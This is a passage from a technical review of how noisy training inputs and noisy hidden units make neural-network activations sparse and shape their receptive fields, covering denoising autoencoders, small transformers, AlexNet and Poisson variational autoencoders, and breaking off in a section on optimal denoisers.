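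These filters are weak evidence of edge detection. As Bricken and colleagues point out, handwritten digits consist of strokes, so a stroke detector may be specific to this dataset. The filters are even weaker evidence of sparsity, because the hidden units were sigmoids, whose outputs are never exactly zero.

A later experiment on photographs provides much better evidence. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) trained 200 hidden units on 12 × 12 patches from Olshausen's whitened natural images. Without noise, the filters looked random. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, they became local, oriented edge detectors. As a control, the researchers replaced the noise with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. They tried ten strengths between 0.0001 and 1, and none produced Gabor-like filters. So noise can produce edge detectors without a sparsity penalty,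 at least on small whitened patches. But these units were also sigmoids, so the filters don't show whether noise makes units inactive.

Poole and colleagues did measure activity, in a digit classifier with two layers of 1,200 ReLU units. They added noise to both the inputs and the hidden units. Each of the three kinds of noise they tried made both layers sparser than in a noiseless network, as measured by population and lifetime sparseness. Noise also reduced errors on the test digits, from 154 to 85 in the best network. But because they also added noise to the hidden units and trained with labels, this doesn't isolate the effect of noisy inputs on unsupervised learning.

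### Ten thousand units and no sparsity penalty

Bricken and colleagues combined ReLU units, photographs, a training loss that used no labels, and noise on the inputs only. They trained their 10,000-unit network on two versions of CIFAR-10, raw pixels and embeddings. The embeddings were 256-number summaries of the images from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They imitate the input to a layer deep inside a network, but labels helped to shape them, so only the pixel experiments are fully unsupervised.

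The clearest measurements of activity come from the embeddings. About half the units are active at the start, as expected with random weights and zero biases. The network becomes fully dense when trained without noise but sparse when trained with it, and more noise leaves a smaller share of units active at the end. Three runs from different random starting weights gave almost the same curves over 800 epochs (passes through the dataset), with no dead units. On raw pixels, sparsity also increased with noise, and a picture of a truck activated fewer than 625 of the 10,000 units at the higher noise levels.

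Networks trained with more noise end up sparser but take longer to start becoming sparse. Biases start at zero and fall at a limited rate, so the weights have to shrink before the biases have much effect. For example, if a unit's incoming weights have length 1, noise with σ = 10 gives its pre-activation a standard deviation of 10. If we ignore the picture's contribution, a bias of −1 then leaves the unit active 46% of the time. If the weights shrink to length 0.1, the same bias leaves it active only 16% of the time. When Bricken and colleagues started networks with smaller weights at σ = 3, the networks became sparse sooner.

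As the biases and weight lengths of the units converge, the number of active units also varies less. Bricken and colleagues compare the result to a TopK layer, and to cortical circuits in which inhibitory neurons silence all but the most active cells. The comparison is loose because a TopK layer activates the same number of units on every input, while with a fixed threshold, more units activate when a picture's contrast increases. The two therefore behave alike only if the inputs are of similar strength.

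The link between noise and activity held for layers of 100 to 100,000 units and for several other image collections, including MNIST. It also held for Laplace noise and for salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to their extreme values.

The results for other activation functions are less consistent. According to the main text, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, generally produces sparsity across datasets, while sigmoid units don't. But in the appendix, both became sparser with noise on raw pixels and both stayed fully dense on embeddings. Neither function gives exact zeros over a range of inputs, so whether a unit counts as active depends on an arbitrary cutoff of 0.0001. On pixels, GELU units formed receptive fields like those in biology. Sigmoid units didn't, although they had learned edge detectors from noisy patches in 2010. Edge detectors therefore don't require exact zeros,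 and the small whitened patches used in 2010 probably made them easier to learn.

### Edge detectors, judged by eye

On raw pixels, recognisable receptive fields first appeared at σ = 0.1 and were clearest between 0.3 and 1.5. At σ = 0.8, the 125 units that responded most to a noisy picture of a car included Gabor and centre-surround filters. The fields took a very long time to form. At σ = 0.3, they still looked more biological after 19,000 epochs (950 million noisy pictures) than after 9,000.

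Bricken and colleagues judged the receptive fields by eye. They didn't fit Gabor functions to them, as Ringach did for macaque cells, or count how many of the 10,000 units had a recognisable field. Their plots show the units that respond most strongly to a few pictures, and these units may not be typical of the layer.

They reply that it is striking that such fields emerge from noisy training at all. This would be a weak argument by itself, because many learning rules produce edge detectors from natural images. It is stronger because a network with the same architecture, trained on the same images without noise, had weights that looked random. The noise therefore made a visible difference, whatever the exact share of edge detectors.

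### The same trade-off as L1 and TopK

In the paper's most useful comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained the same network with three sources of sparsity, using seven noise levels, five L1 penalty weights, and seven values of k between 3 and 3,000. They trained on raw pixels for 2,000 epochs and removed the noise between epochs 1,000 and 1,500 so that they could compare errors on clean pictures.

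All three methods followed the same trade-off, in which sparser networks reconstructed new pictures less accurately. At a given level of sparsity, noise therefore gave no better accuracy than an explicit constraint. The advantages of noise are practical. An L1 penalty needs a limit on weight lengths, and TopK needs someone to choose k and introduce it gradually. Noise needs neither, although someone still has to choose σ.

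The main text criticises L1 for creating sparsity by killing units and presents noise as different. The appendix only partly supports that contrast, because sparser networks had more dead units with every method, including noise. Dead units accounted for most of the sparsity under TopK, but only some of it under L1 or noise.

The receptive fields differed more than the errors did. With each weight vector fixed at length 1, the two largest L1 penalties gave Gabor filters but no center-surround filters. Without that constraint, L1 networks still became sparse but did not learn recognisable fields. This is perhaps the most informative result in the comparison, because it shows that training on real photographs with a sparsity penalty can produce sparse activations without edge detectors.

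The TopK networks did worst. Their most active units had large, nearly uniform weights, and many other units had memorised particular training pictures, including dogs and frogs. On their conference poster, however, Bricken and colleagues list Gabor filters as the result for both L1 and TopK. The comparison also put TopK at a disadvantage because it did not fix the length of each weight vector, which Bricken had done in earlier work with TopK networks to prevent a few units from dominating.

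### What remains when the noise stops

Networks trained on noisy inputs can stay sparse after the noise is removed. Bricken and colleagues trained networks on noisy embeddings for 800 epochs, then reduced the noise to zero over the next 800. The networks remained about as sparse as before, and their reconstruction errors were no worse than that of a network trained without noise.

On clean data, a sparse network and a dense one can do equally well, because with 10,000 units for 256 numbers there are many ways to reconstruct the inputs. Noise pushes training towards a sparse solution, and the clean loss then does little to move the network away from it. Switching off the noise late in training is therefore a poor test of whether noise is necessary. Training without noise from the start is a better test, and networks trained that way became dense.

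The effect is weaker in classifiers. Without noise, 66% of units were active and accuracy on new pictures was 93.4%. Early training with noise of σ = 0.1 or 0.3 reduced the share of active units to 55% or 45%, respectively, and raised accuracy to 94.3%. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a classifier can tolerate more interference between units because it only has to sort pictures into ten groups.

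Removing the noise also left some units dead in autoencoders trained at σ = 0.8 or above and in classifiers trained at σ = 3 or above. Bricken and colleagues suppose that clean data occupy a smaller volume than noisy data, which leaves some units outside it.

Some of those units may never have detected anything. Suppose a unit's pre-activation on every clean picture is below zero by three standard deviations of the noise. The unit is dead on clean pictures, but noise would still activate it about 68 times in each pass through the 50,000 training pictures, so it would count as alive until the noise was removed. The absence of dead units during noisy training therefore doesn't show that every unit detects something in the pictures.

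### How Adam kills units

Units can also die while noise is still being added, depending on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its current gradient. Adam, a popular alternative, bases the change on a running average of recent gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. This usually speeds up training but works badly for rarely active units.

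Bricken and colleagues trained 1,000 units on embeddings with Adam and σ = 3 for well beyond 800 epochs. By epoch 800, the error and the share of active units had settled, and almost no units were dead. Units then began to die, and eventually about 92% were dead, but neither the training nor the validation error changed.

The main experiment also ran for 800 epochs and reported no dead units. This could be partly because of when training stopped, though the experiment used ten times as many units, so its timing may differ.

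With 92% of the layer dead, only about 80 units are left to represent 256 numbers, so the network is no longer overcomplete. If each picture activates 40 units, for example, the layer looks 96% sparse, but the remaining units are active half the time. This is close to layer B in the first section's table. Because so many units can die, a layer's width is also a poor measure of how many features it has learned.

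Bricken and colleagues blame what they call stale momentum. While a unit is inactive its gradient is zero, but Adam keeps moving its weights according to the average of past gradients. The average of squared gradients also shrinks while the unit is inactive, so the next gradient causes an unusually large step. With Adam's usual settings, one gradient after a very long inactive period moves a weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of how small that gradient is. Most of this movement happens after the unit has become inactive again. The weights of a rarely active unit can therefore drift to values at which no input activates it.

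The pattern of dead units fits this explanation. Fewer units died with larger batches, which are more likely to contain an input that activates a given unit. Fewer also died on raw pixels, which are more varied than the embeddings. But this is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why losing 920 units does no harm. Perhaps noise of σ = 3 leaves so little detail that 80 units are enough to represent it.

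### Success in a small transformer

Bricken and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each model had three blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer. They added noise to the input of every feedforward layer for the first 200,000 steps, then continued training without it to 1.7 million steps. The table shows the final share of active units in each feedforward layer and the share of tokens predicted correctly in new text.

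| Early noise (σ) | Layer 1 active | Layer 2 active | Layer 3 active | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 0.437 |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 0.442 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 0.440 |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.420 |

At σ = 3, activity fell by between half and nearly nine-tenths, depending on the layer, with no loss of accuracy. No units were dead, and the sparsity lasted through more than a million steps of ordinary training. Only the heaviest noise made the model noticeably worse. These results are the best evidence that the effect isn't limited to autoencoders or images.

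Even the model trained without noise had fewer than a third of its units active, so noise can't be the only source of sparsity in a transformer. The experiment shows that noise can make a language model sparser. It doesn't show that the units become easier to interpret, because it measured activity and accuracy, not what the units respond to.

### Failures in other deep networks

The results were worse in a network that classified the embeddings using three hidden layers of 200 units. Bricken and colleagues added noise to the inputs and removed it by epoch 1,000 of 2,000. The second and third layers were sparser with more noise, but the first wasn't. When the network was trained with Adam, dead units caused almost all of this sparsity.

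The main text reports that two other optimizers, SGD and SparseAdam (a version of Adam that doesn't update inactive units), solved the problem. But the appendix shows that SparseAdam's networks used negative biases while the noise was on, then lost units and developed positive biases after it stopped. With SGD, the second layer had no dead units, but the third had some. Validation accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 92.8% throughout, so it couldn't be used to identify which networks had lost most of their units.

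The experiment with AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, clearly failed. The network trained on raw pixels for 3,500 epochs, with noise at full strength for the first 1,000 and none after 1,500. The table gives its final accuracy on new images.

| Early noise (σ) | Adam | SparseAdam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 82.0% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
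| 1.5 | 54.0% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 59.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 61.3% | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% |

All of these networks classified their training images perfectly, so the noise hurt generalization rather than the ability to fit the data. Under Adam, even the weakest noise lowered test accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and 2,000 epochs of training without noise didn't reverse the drop. The drop was smaller under SGD, but mainly because SGD did badly without noise too.

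Bricken and colleagues first suspected dead units, which caused most of AlexNet's apparent sparsity. But training with SGD left no dead units, and accuracy still fell. Changing how the network pools its convolutional outputs didn't help either. When they added the noise after the convolutional layers instead, accuracy was 70% to 76%, still well below 82%. They suspect that convolutional layers are incompatible with noisy training, but they didn't test why.

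For every optimizer in the table, the heaviest noise (σ = 10) gave the best result of the noisy runs. If noise did harm by making the network too sparse, the heaviest noise should have given the worst result. Something else about the early noisy phase seems to have left the network in a poor state for later training.

### A network that denoises with half its units active

Plain SGD finds a half-active solution on the embeddings when batches are large or learning rates are low. This is the most serious challenge to the theory. Bricken and colleagues studied it with 1,000 units and 5,000 of the embeddings, at three noise levels. The biases didn't move in the half-active networks. All the runs, sparse or half-active, reached the same training loss, and none had dead units.

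Their argument that the noise averages out assumes that its contribution to the gradient has a mean of zero, so that a large batch, or many small steps, would cancel it. The simplest possible denoiser shows that the mean isn't zero. This network multiplies a noisy number x + ε by a. The gradient of its squared error with respect to a, averaged over the noise, is

$$-2x^2(1-a) + 2a\sigma^2.$$

The second term comes entirely from the noise. With x = 1, a = 1 and σ = 1, the clean gradient is zero but the average noisy gradient is 2. Individual noisy gradients have a standard deviation of about 3.5. Averaging over a batch of 10,000 such examples reduces this to 0.035, so the batch gradient is very close to 2. A large batch therefore averages out the fluctuations without weakening the noise penalty.

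A footnote in the 2023 paper also counts against the averaging explanation. Without noise, these networks become fully dense, but with noise and large batches, activity stays at about 50%. The noise therefore still has some effect with large batches, since activity should otherwise rise to 100%.

A possible explanation is that the half-active networks act as linear denoisers. Like the copying network in the first section, they could use pairs of ReLU units with opposite weights, one for positive values and one for negative. A layer of such pairs would have half its units active on every input and all its biases at zero, which matches what Bricken and colleagues found. It could also handle noise well by shrinking the directions in which the data vary least. For Gaussian data, no denoiser does better than the best linear one. If the embeddings are close enough to Gaussian, thresholds would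 improve denoising little, and sparse and half-active networks could reach similar losses. Comparing the half-active networks with the best linear denoiser would test this explanation.

The pixel results are also consistent with this. Photographs are far from Gaussian, so thresholds should reduce the error. Full-batch training on pixels still produced a sparse network, and the sparse solution had lower training and validation losses.

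This doesn't explain why small batches made networks sparse on the embeddings. When two solutions have nearly the same loss, the random fluctuations that Arpit and colleagues pointed to may determine which one training reaches.

Experiments with noisy labels also suggest that large batches don't generally prevent sparsity. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports sparse activation patterns in ReLU networks trained this way, from a single neuron to a CIFAR-10 image classifier. Most of the small experiments used one example per update, but larger batches gave similar results. Label noise affects the loss differently from input noise, so this is only indirect evidence.

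### Replications

No independent replication of the 2023 experiments seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026, although the code is public. Bricken's 2025 thesis presents the same work again. The closest follow-up, a theoretical post on the forum LessWrong called *A tale of three theories*, addresses the different problem of whether a network with a narrow hidden layer can reconstruct noisy inputs that are already sparse. The narrow layer has to store features in superposition, which a layer of 10,000 units has enough capacity to avoid.

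Older work by other groups supports the sparsity and the edge detectors separately. Nobody outside the original group appears to have checked whether the two emerge together on whole photographs, or tried to replicate the sparsity in GPT-2 and the damage to AlexNet.

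## How do the place and amount of noise change the receptive fields?

In their main experiments, Bricken and colleagues added noise only to the inputs. Real neurons are also noisy, and noise inside a network has different effects. When each unit has its own noise, it helps to have several units carry the same signal, but this doesn't help when the noise comes from the input. A network can also reduce the effect of internal noise by making its activations larger, so most models with internal noise penalize or limit activity. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the noise.

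### A model with noisy inputs and noisy units

Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, put noise in both places. The response of unit j in their model is

$$h_j = f_j\big(w_j\cdot(x+\varepsilon)\big) + n_j,$$

where ε is the input noise and n_j is the unit's own output noise. Each filter w_j has length 1. The model learns the function f_j along with the filter, and f_j can take almost any shape as long as it never decreases, so nothing forces it to have a threshold. Training maximises

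$$I(x;h) - \lambda\sum_j \langle h_j\rangle.$$

The first term is the mutual information between the image and the responses, which measures in bits how much the responses reduce uncertainty about the image. The second is a penalty on firing, which represents the energy that spikes use.

Karklin and Simoncelli trained 100 units on 16 × 16 patches of outdoor photographs. They didn't whiten the patches, so coarse patterns had much more variance than fine ones. The pixels had a standard deviation of 1 and the input noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, but some coarse patterns exceeded the noise by more than 40 decibels, a factor of 100 in amplitude. The output noise had a standard deviation of 2, which they chose to match the variability of retinal ganglion cells. The average response was one spike per patch, half the size of the output noise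 (a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 decibels).

The units learned center-surround filters instead of edge detectors. Of the 100 units, 41 were On-center, meaning they responded to a bright spot with a darker surround. The rest were Off-center, with the opposite preference and smaller filters. Each group covered the whole patch. In primate retinas, Off-center cells also outnumber On-center cells and have smaller receptive fields.

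The learned functions were hard rectifiers, much like a ReLU with a bias. The penalty on firing helps explain why. Suppose a filter's output is 0 on 80% of patches, +5 on 10% and −5 on 10%. Firing rates can't be negative, so a single unit that encodes all three values needs a resting rate of 5, and it averages 5 spikes per patch. If an On unit encodes the positive values and an Off unit encodes the negative ones, both can rest at zero. Each then fires 5 spikes on a tenth of the patches, for a combined average of 1 spike per patch.

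The thresholds were near the most common filter output, so each unit was probably active on roughly half of the patches. The model therefore explains rectification better than it explains strong sparsity.

Karklin and Simoncelli's estimate of the information treats each f_j as a straight line over the range of the noise. This is inaccurate at a sharp threshold, for the same reason that the Taylor expansion was inaccurate for ReLU units. They think this is unlikely to have systematically affected their findings.

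### Changing the amount of noise

When Karklin and Simoncelli reduced both kinds of noise to a standard deviation of 0.1, the filters became localized and oriented, and the functions became smooth curves. With no noise and as many units as pixels, the learning rule for the filters becomes that of independent component analysis, which also finds edges.

They also reduced the input noise to 0.1 while leaving the output noise at 2. The filters shrank and fewer of them were On-center, though adding more units restored the balance between On and Off. The filters didn't turn into edge detectors, so at this low level of input noise, the output noise determined whether the model learned edges or spots.

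Karklin and Simoncelli put the oriented filters from the low-noise model into the noisy one and relearned only the functions f_j. They did the same with principal components. Filters that didn't suit the noise transmitted about 10 fewer bits per patch for the same number of spikes, or needed about 50% more spikes to transmit the same information.

Bricken and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with their own finding that noise produces center-surround fields. They suggest that such fields are less sensitive to noise because they cover a smaller part of the image. Karklin and Simoncelli's results don't fit that explanation well, since their filters got larger as input noise increased. A filter of length 1 also passes on the same amount of pixel noise however many pixels it covers. A larger filter gains signal, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values but unrelated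 noise.

These results also don't isolate the effect of noise, because the penalty on firing was present at every noise level. Karklin and Simoncelli adjusted the penalty's weight, λ, to give an average of one spike per patch, so they set the average activity and the model learned only how to use it. The penalty was also necessary for the output noise to matter. Without it, each unit could have raised its firing rate until noise with a standard deviation of 2 was negligible.

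They also don't treat their oriented filters as a prediction about visual cortex. The cortex receives signals that have already picked up noise in the retina and beyond, so a noiseless model doesn't describe its input.

### Noisy units favour redundancy

If two units measure the same quantity and each has its own noise of variance 1, their average has noise of variance 0.5. So duplicating a unit helps here, unlike in the earlier example, where two identical units receive the same input noise.

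*Sparse Coding of Natural Images Using an Overcomplete Set* (Doi and Lewicki, 2004) describes a model in which noise is added to the outputs of linear units and a linear decoder reconstructs the image from them. The loss combines the reconstruction error, a sparsity penalty, and a term that holds the variance of each unit's output near a target. Without the variance term, training could reduce the effect of the noise by making the outputs larger, or reduce the sparsity penalty by making them smaller.

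The first test used two units on artificial data made from two sparse sources. Without noise, the units found the two sources, as independent component analysis would. When the noise variance was 80% of the signal variance, both units pointed nearly along the first principal component, so they measured the direction of largest variance twice instead of separating the sources. In this test, noise in the units worked against sparsity.

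The results on photographs were less extreme. Doi and Lewicki used 8 × 8 patches without whitening and removed only the average brightness, which left 63 dimensions. With 63 units, the filters stayed localized and oriented even at 80% noise but shifted towards coarser patterns. Coarse patterns contain most of the variance in photographs, so transmitting them matters most when capacity is limited.

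| Number of units | Noise variance (share of signal variance) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 63 | 20% | 10.1% |
| 63 | 40% | 15.7% |
| 63 | 80% | 23.8% |
| 126 | 80% | 15.5% |
| 252 | 80% | 9.7% |
| 504 | 80% | 6.2% |

For comparison, filters from independent component analysis gave an error of 82.7% at 80% noise, because they transmit every direction equally well regardless of its variance. The table also shows that using eight times as many units almost exactly offset eight times as much noise. An overcomplete code can therefore be useful for reasons other than finding more features, since many unreliable units can represent the input about as accurately as a few reliable ones.

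The larger populations also learned filters at a wider range of scales, which is closer to what is seen in V1. But the range was still only about one octave, compared with two or three in recordings.

It isn't clear why Doi and Lewicki's filters stayed oriented while Karklin and Simoncelli's became center-surround. Doi and Lewicki's model had an explicit sparsity penalty, which favors edges, and no input noise. Its units were also linear, and its output noise was probably weaker. No one seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

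### The penalty for noise on hidden units

For an autoencoder with a linear decoder, the effect of hidden noise on the loss is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose each activation h_j gets its own noise n_j with mean zero. The output then changes by Σ n_j d_j, where d_j is the unit's atom. The noise values are independent, so products of different ones average to zero, and the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|r-\sum_j n_j d_j\Big\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(n_j)\,\|d_j\|^2,$$

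where r is the clean reconstruction error. Poole and colleagues give this formula, which, unlike their formula for input noise, is correct. Of the three terms that input noise adds to the loss, only the counterpart of the sparsity term remains. The margin term vanishes because the noise doesn't shift the average activation, and the specialization term vanishes because the units don't share their noise.

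The penalty's effect depends on how the noise varies with the activation. The last column of the table shows how the penalty changes if a unit's activations become ten times larger and its atom ten times shorter, which leaves the clean reconstruction unchanged.

| Hidden noise | Variance | Penalty | Penalty after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed size | σ² | σ² Σ‖d_j‖² | 1/100 as large |
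| Poisson-like | h_j | Σ h_j‖d_j‖² | 1/10 as large |
| Dropout | h_j² | Σ h_j²‖d_j‖² | Unchanged |

Noise of a fixed size acts as weight decay on the decoder. This penalty doesn't depend on the activations, so it doesn't directly favour sparsity.

Dropout silences units at random during training. The variance in the table is for a unit that dropout silences half the time and doubles otherwise, which keeps its average the same. The resulting penalty grows with the square of the activations, so it sets none of them to zero and favours spreading activity across units. With atoms of length 1, the penalty is 1 for one unit with an activation of 1, but 0.5 in total for two identical units with activations of 0.5.

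Poisson-like noise, whose variance equals the activation, gives a penalty equal to a weighted sum of activations, which is exactly an L1 penalty if every atom has length 1. Poole and colleagues note that cortical neurons have roughly this kind of noise, with a variance in spike count about equal to the mean. *A hitchhiker's guide to Poisson gradient estimation* (2026) cites recordings going back to the 1970s that support this. So a network of spiking neurons could in principle have a sparsity penalty because active neurons are noisier, without anything that measures or limits its activity.

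There is a catch, though. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular and have length ℓ, and let p be the projection of the image onto an atom's direction. Minimising the loss gives a contribution from that atom of

$$\ell h = \max(p-\ell/2,\ 0).$$

This is soft thresholding with a threshold of ℓ/2. If ℓ = 1 and p = 2, the unit's activation is 1.5. If ℓ = 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the activation rises to 19.5. The code with shorter atoms is more accurate because the noise averages out over many small spikes. Training would therefore keep shortening the atoms until the threshold disappeared. Like the L1 penalty, Poisson-like noise needs something else to fix the scale of the atoms.

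### What hidden noise did in experiments

Poole and colleagues' experiments show that noise in the hidden layer changes what autoencoders learn. Because the hidden units were sigmoids, the experiments don't show that this noise makes the autoencoders sparse.

They trained 250 units on 10,000 handwritten digits, varying the amount of noise on the inputs and on the hidden units. Without noise, the filters captured little recognisable structure. More input noise produced larger local features. More hidden noise again favoured coarser, more global features, such as long strokes or whole segments of a digit.

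Adding dropout on the hidden units also improved denoising. On patches of natural images, the average error fell from 3.2 with input noise alone to 2.5 with both, although the test images had only input noise.

Another experiment used autoencoders with 2,000 units as the starting point for digit classifiers. The table shows the classifiers' errors on the test digits after ordinary training.

| Noise while training the autoencoder | Test errors |
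|---|---|
| None | 164 |
| Input only | 145 |
| Input and fixed Gaussian hidden noise | 159 |
| Input and Poisson-like hidden noise | 143 |
| Input and dropout | 138 |

Fixed Gaussian noise gave worse results than input noise alone. Poole and colleagues explain that it only adds weight decay, as the formula predicts.

But fixed Gaussian noise did much better in their deep classifier, where it gave the fewest errors and the sparsest second layer. The formula assumes a linear decoder, but here the noise on the first layer's outputs went into a second layer of ReLU units, which could use thresholds to block it. The same noise can therefore act as weight decay in a shallow autoencoder and promote sparsity in a deeper network.

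### Poisson variational autoencoders

A newer family of models combines Poisson noise with a penalty that fixes the noise's scale. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each hidden unit, and the decoder receives a random sample from it. The loss includes a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL term, which measures how far this distribution is from a prior. The prior is the distribution the unit would have if it didn't depend on the image. Most VAEs use Gaussian distributions, but *Poisson Variational Autoencoder* (Vafaii, Galor and Yates, 2024) replaces them with Poisson spike counts.

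Let h_j now be the unit's firing rate for the image, and ρ_j its resting rate under the prior. With a linear decoder, the loss is

$$\Big\|x-\sum_j h_jd_j\Big\|^2+\sum_j h_j\|d_j\|^2+\beta\sum_j \rho_j\,g\!\left(\frac{h_j}{\rho_j}\right),\qquad g(y)=1-y+y\ln y.$$

The second term is the penalty for Poisson-like hidden noise from the previous table. The third is the KL term, with weight β. If ρ_j is 0.1, the KL term is 0.1β at a firing rate of 0 and 1.4β at a rate of 1. If ρ_j and the firing rate are both ten times higher, so is the KL term. Shortening the atoms indefinitely therefore no longer helps, because the extra spikes eventually increase the KL term by more than the improved accuracy reduces the other terms.

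Vafaii and colleagues trained 512 units on whitened 16 × 16 patches of natural images, and the atoms became Gabor-like filters comparable to those from sparse coding. Lifetime sparseness averaged 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 and 0.96 for two standard sparse coding algorithms. A Gaussian VAE instead learned principal components and many atoms that looked like noise.

About 2% of the Poisson units were "dead", compared with about 80% in the Gaussian VAE. Unlike earlier in this report, "dead" here means that a unit ignores the image but still outputs random samples from its prior.

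The best sparse coding algorithm reconstructed patches much more accurately than the Poisson VAE at similar sparsity. Most of the gap disappeared when Vafaii and colleagues kept the VAE's atoms but used that algorithm to find the activations. The VAE had therefore learned good atoms, but its encoder was poor at finding the activations, as were the encoders of the sparse autoencoders trained on artificial data.

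### Comparing kinds of hidden noise

In *Brain-like variational inference*, Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) replaced the encoder with a gradual process in which active units suppress others with similar atoms. They trained three versions with different distributions for the hidden units: Poisson counts, Gaussian samples, and Gaussian samples passed through ReLU.

| Hidden units | Share of zeros | Share of variance explained | Learned atoms |
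|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 77% | 0.83 | Gabor-like |
| Gaussian, then ReLU | 58% | 0.82 | Localized, pixel-like |
| Gaussian | 0% | 0.87 | Unstructured |

This is the most direct evidence that the kind of noise inside a network affects its receptive fields. But changing the distribution changes both the noise and the KL term, so the table doesn't show which of them produces Gabor filters. The Poisson version also matched a standard sparse coding algorithm on accuracy and sparsity combined.

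Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, separated the effect of the KL penalty from that of Poisson noise by changing only β, the penalty's weight. They used one-step encoders with between 64 and 2,048 hidden units. As β rose from 0.01 to 8, the average activity of the Poisson models fell by nearly two orders of magnitude, and at the highest values almost all units were silent. The noise was Poisson at every β, so the penalty itself had a very large effect on sparsity. Poisson noise with hardly any penalty left the network much more active.

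Bricken and colleagues expected noise to make VAE activations sparser only if the hidden units were rectified. Vafaii and Yates agree that rectification lets a unit suppress its noise by moving far below zero, but in the version with rectified Gaussian units, only about half the activations were zero at every β from 1 upwards.

The VAE isn't a fair test of noisy inputs, however, because its encoder sets how much noise each unit has, and the Gaussian KL term penalizes a unit for moving away from its prior, even if its activity moves closer to zero. Units that ignore the image may also account for many of the zeros, since a Gaussian centred on zero gives a negative sample half the time.

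Vafaii and Yates summarise the difference between the two KL terms as "silence is cheap" for Poisson units and "ignorance is cheap" for Gaussian ones, which can lower their KL term by having a very uncertain prior. They also write that zero activity is the only state that minimises the Poisson KL term, but their formula doesn't support this. A unit that fires 100 spikes on every image has h_j = ρ_j, and g(1) = 0, so its KL term is also zero. The KL term penalises a unit for responding differently to different images, more heavily at higher firing rates. Only the noise penalty discourages a unit from firing constantly.

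Real neurons are often noisier than a Poisson process. In *Negative Binomial Variational Autoencoders for Overdispersed Latent Modeling*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial one, whose variance is h + h²/k, where h is the mean and k sets how much the variance exceeds it. With a linear decoder, the noise penalty would combine the L1-like penalty from Poisson noise with the squared penalty from dropout. Zhang and colleagues report better reconstructions and generated images than a Poisson VAE, but we can't tell from those results whether the extra noise makes receptive fields more or less like edges.

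### How networks escape noise in deeper layers

The rescaling that weakens fixed Gaussian noise in an autoencoder also happens in ordinary deep networks. This is why the noise had little effect when Bricken and colleagues added it just before the second or third layer of a network with three hidden layers.

A ReLU network can easily reduce the effect of noise added between its layers by scaling up its activations, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). If a layer's weights and biases grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to a tenth, the network computes the same function on clean data, but noise added between the two layers has a tenth of its former effect. The loss doesn't penalize this change unless the designer adds a limit on weights or activity. The network can't reduce the effect of input noise this way, because it can't scale up the photographs' pixel values before the noise is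 added.

In AlexNet, noise after the convolutional layers made those layers more active, which works against sparsity. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this extra activity may have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

Bricken and colleagues' small GPT-2 models became sparse even though noise was added before every feedforward layer. These models use layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size just before the feedforward weights. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this, together with the connections that carry activations past each layer, may explain why the models avoided the dead units and loss of accuracy seen in AlexNet. Normalization could also have prevented the models from drowning out the noise by growing their weights, provided the noise was added after the rescaling. Even then, layer normalization usually ends by multiplying each activation by a learned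 factor, which could grow in the same way as the weights. Training the same models with those factors fixed, and again without normalization, would show whether normalization keeps the noise effective.

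## Do modern image denoisers contain sparse features?

Many of the best-known image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths from images. They create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. Their training loss is essentially that of a denoising autoencoder, with no sparsity penalty, but the networks are far larger than the shallow ones in which noisy inputs produced sparse activity. If noise makes units sparse and feature-like, diffusion models should contain such units too. How strongly we should expect them depends on what the best possible denoiser does.

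### The best denoiser of a sparse signal

Suppose a number x is zero nine times in ten and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with variance 9. We see only y = x + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the mean of x given y.

If x is zero, y is pure noise. If it isn't, y has variance 10, and the best estimate is 0.9y, by the shrinkage formula for Gaussian data. The best overall estimate is therefore 0.9y multiplied by the probability that x isn't zero:

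$$\hat{x}(y)=0.9\,y\cdot\frac{0.1\,N(y;10)}{0.1\,N(y;10)+0.9\,N(y;1)}$$

Here N(y; v) is the density at y of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. The last column of the table gives the best estimates for a Gaussian source with variance 0.9, the same as the overall variance of the sparse source.

| Observation y | Probability that x isn't zero | Best estimate, sparse source | Best estimate, Gaussian source |
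|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 3.5 | 1.9 |

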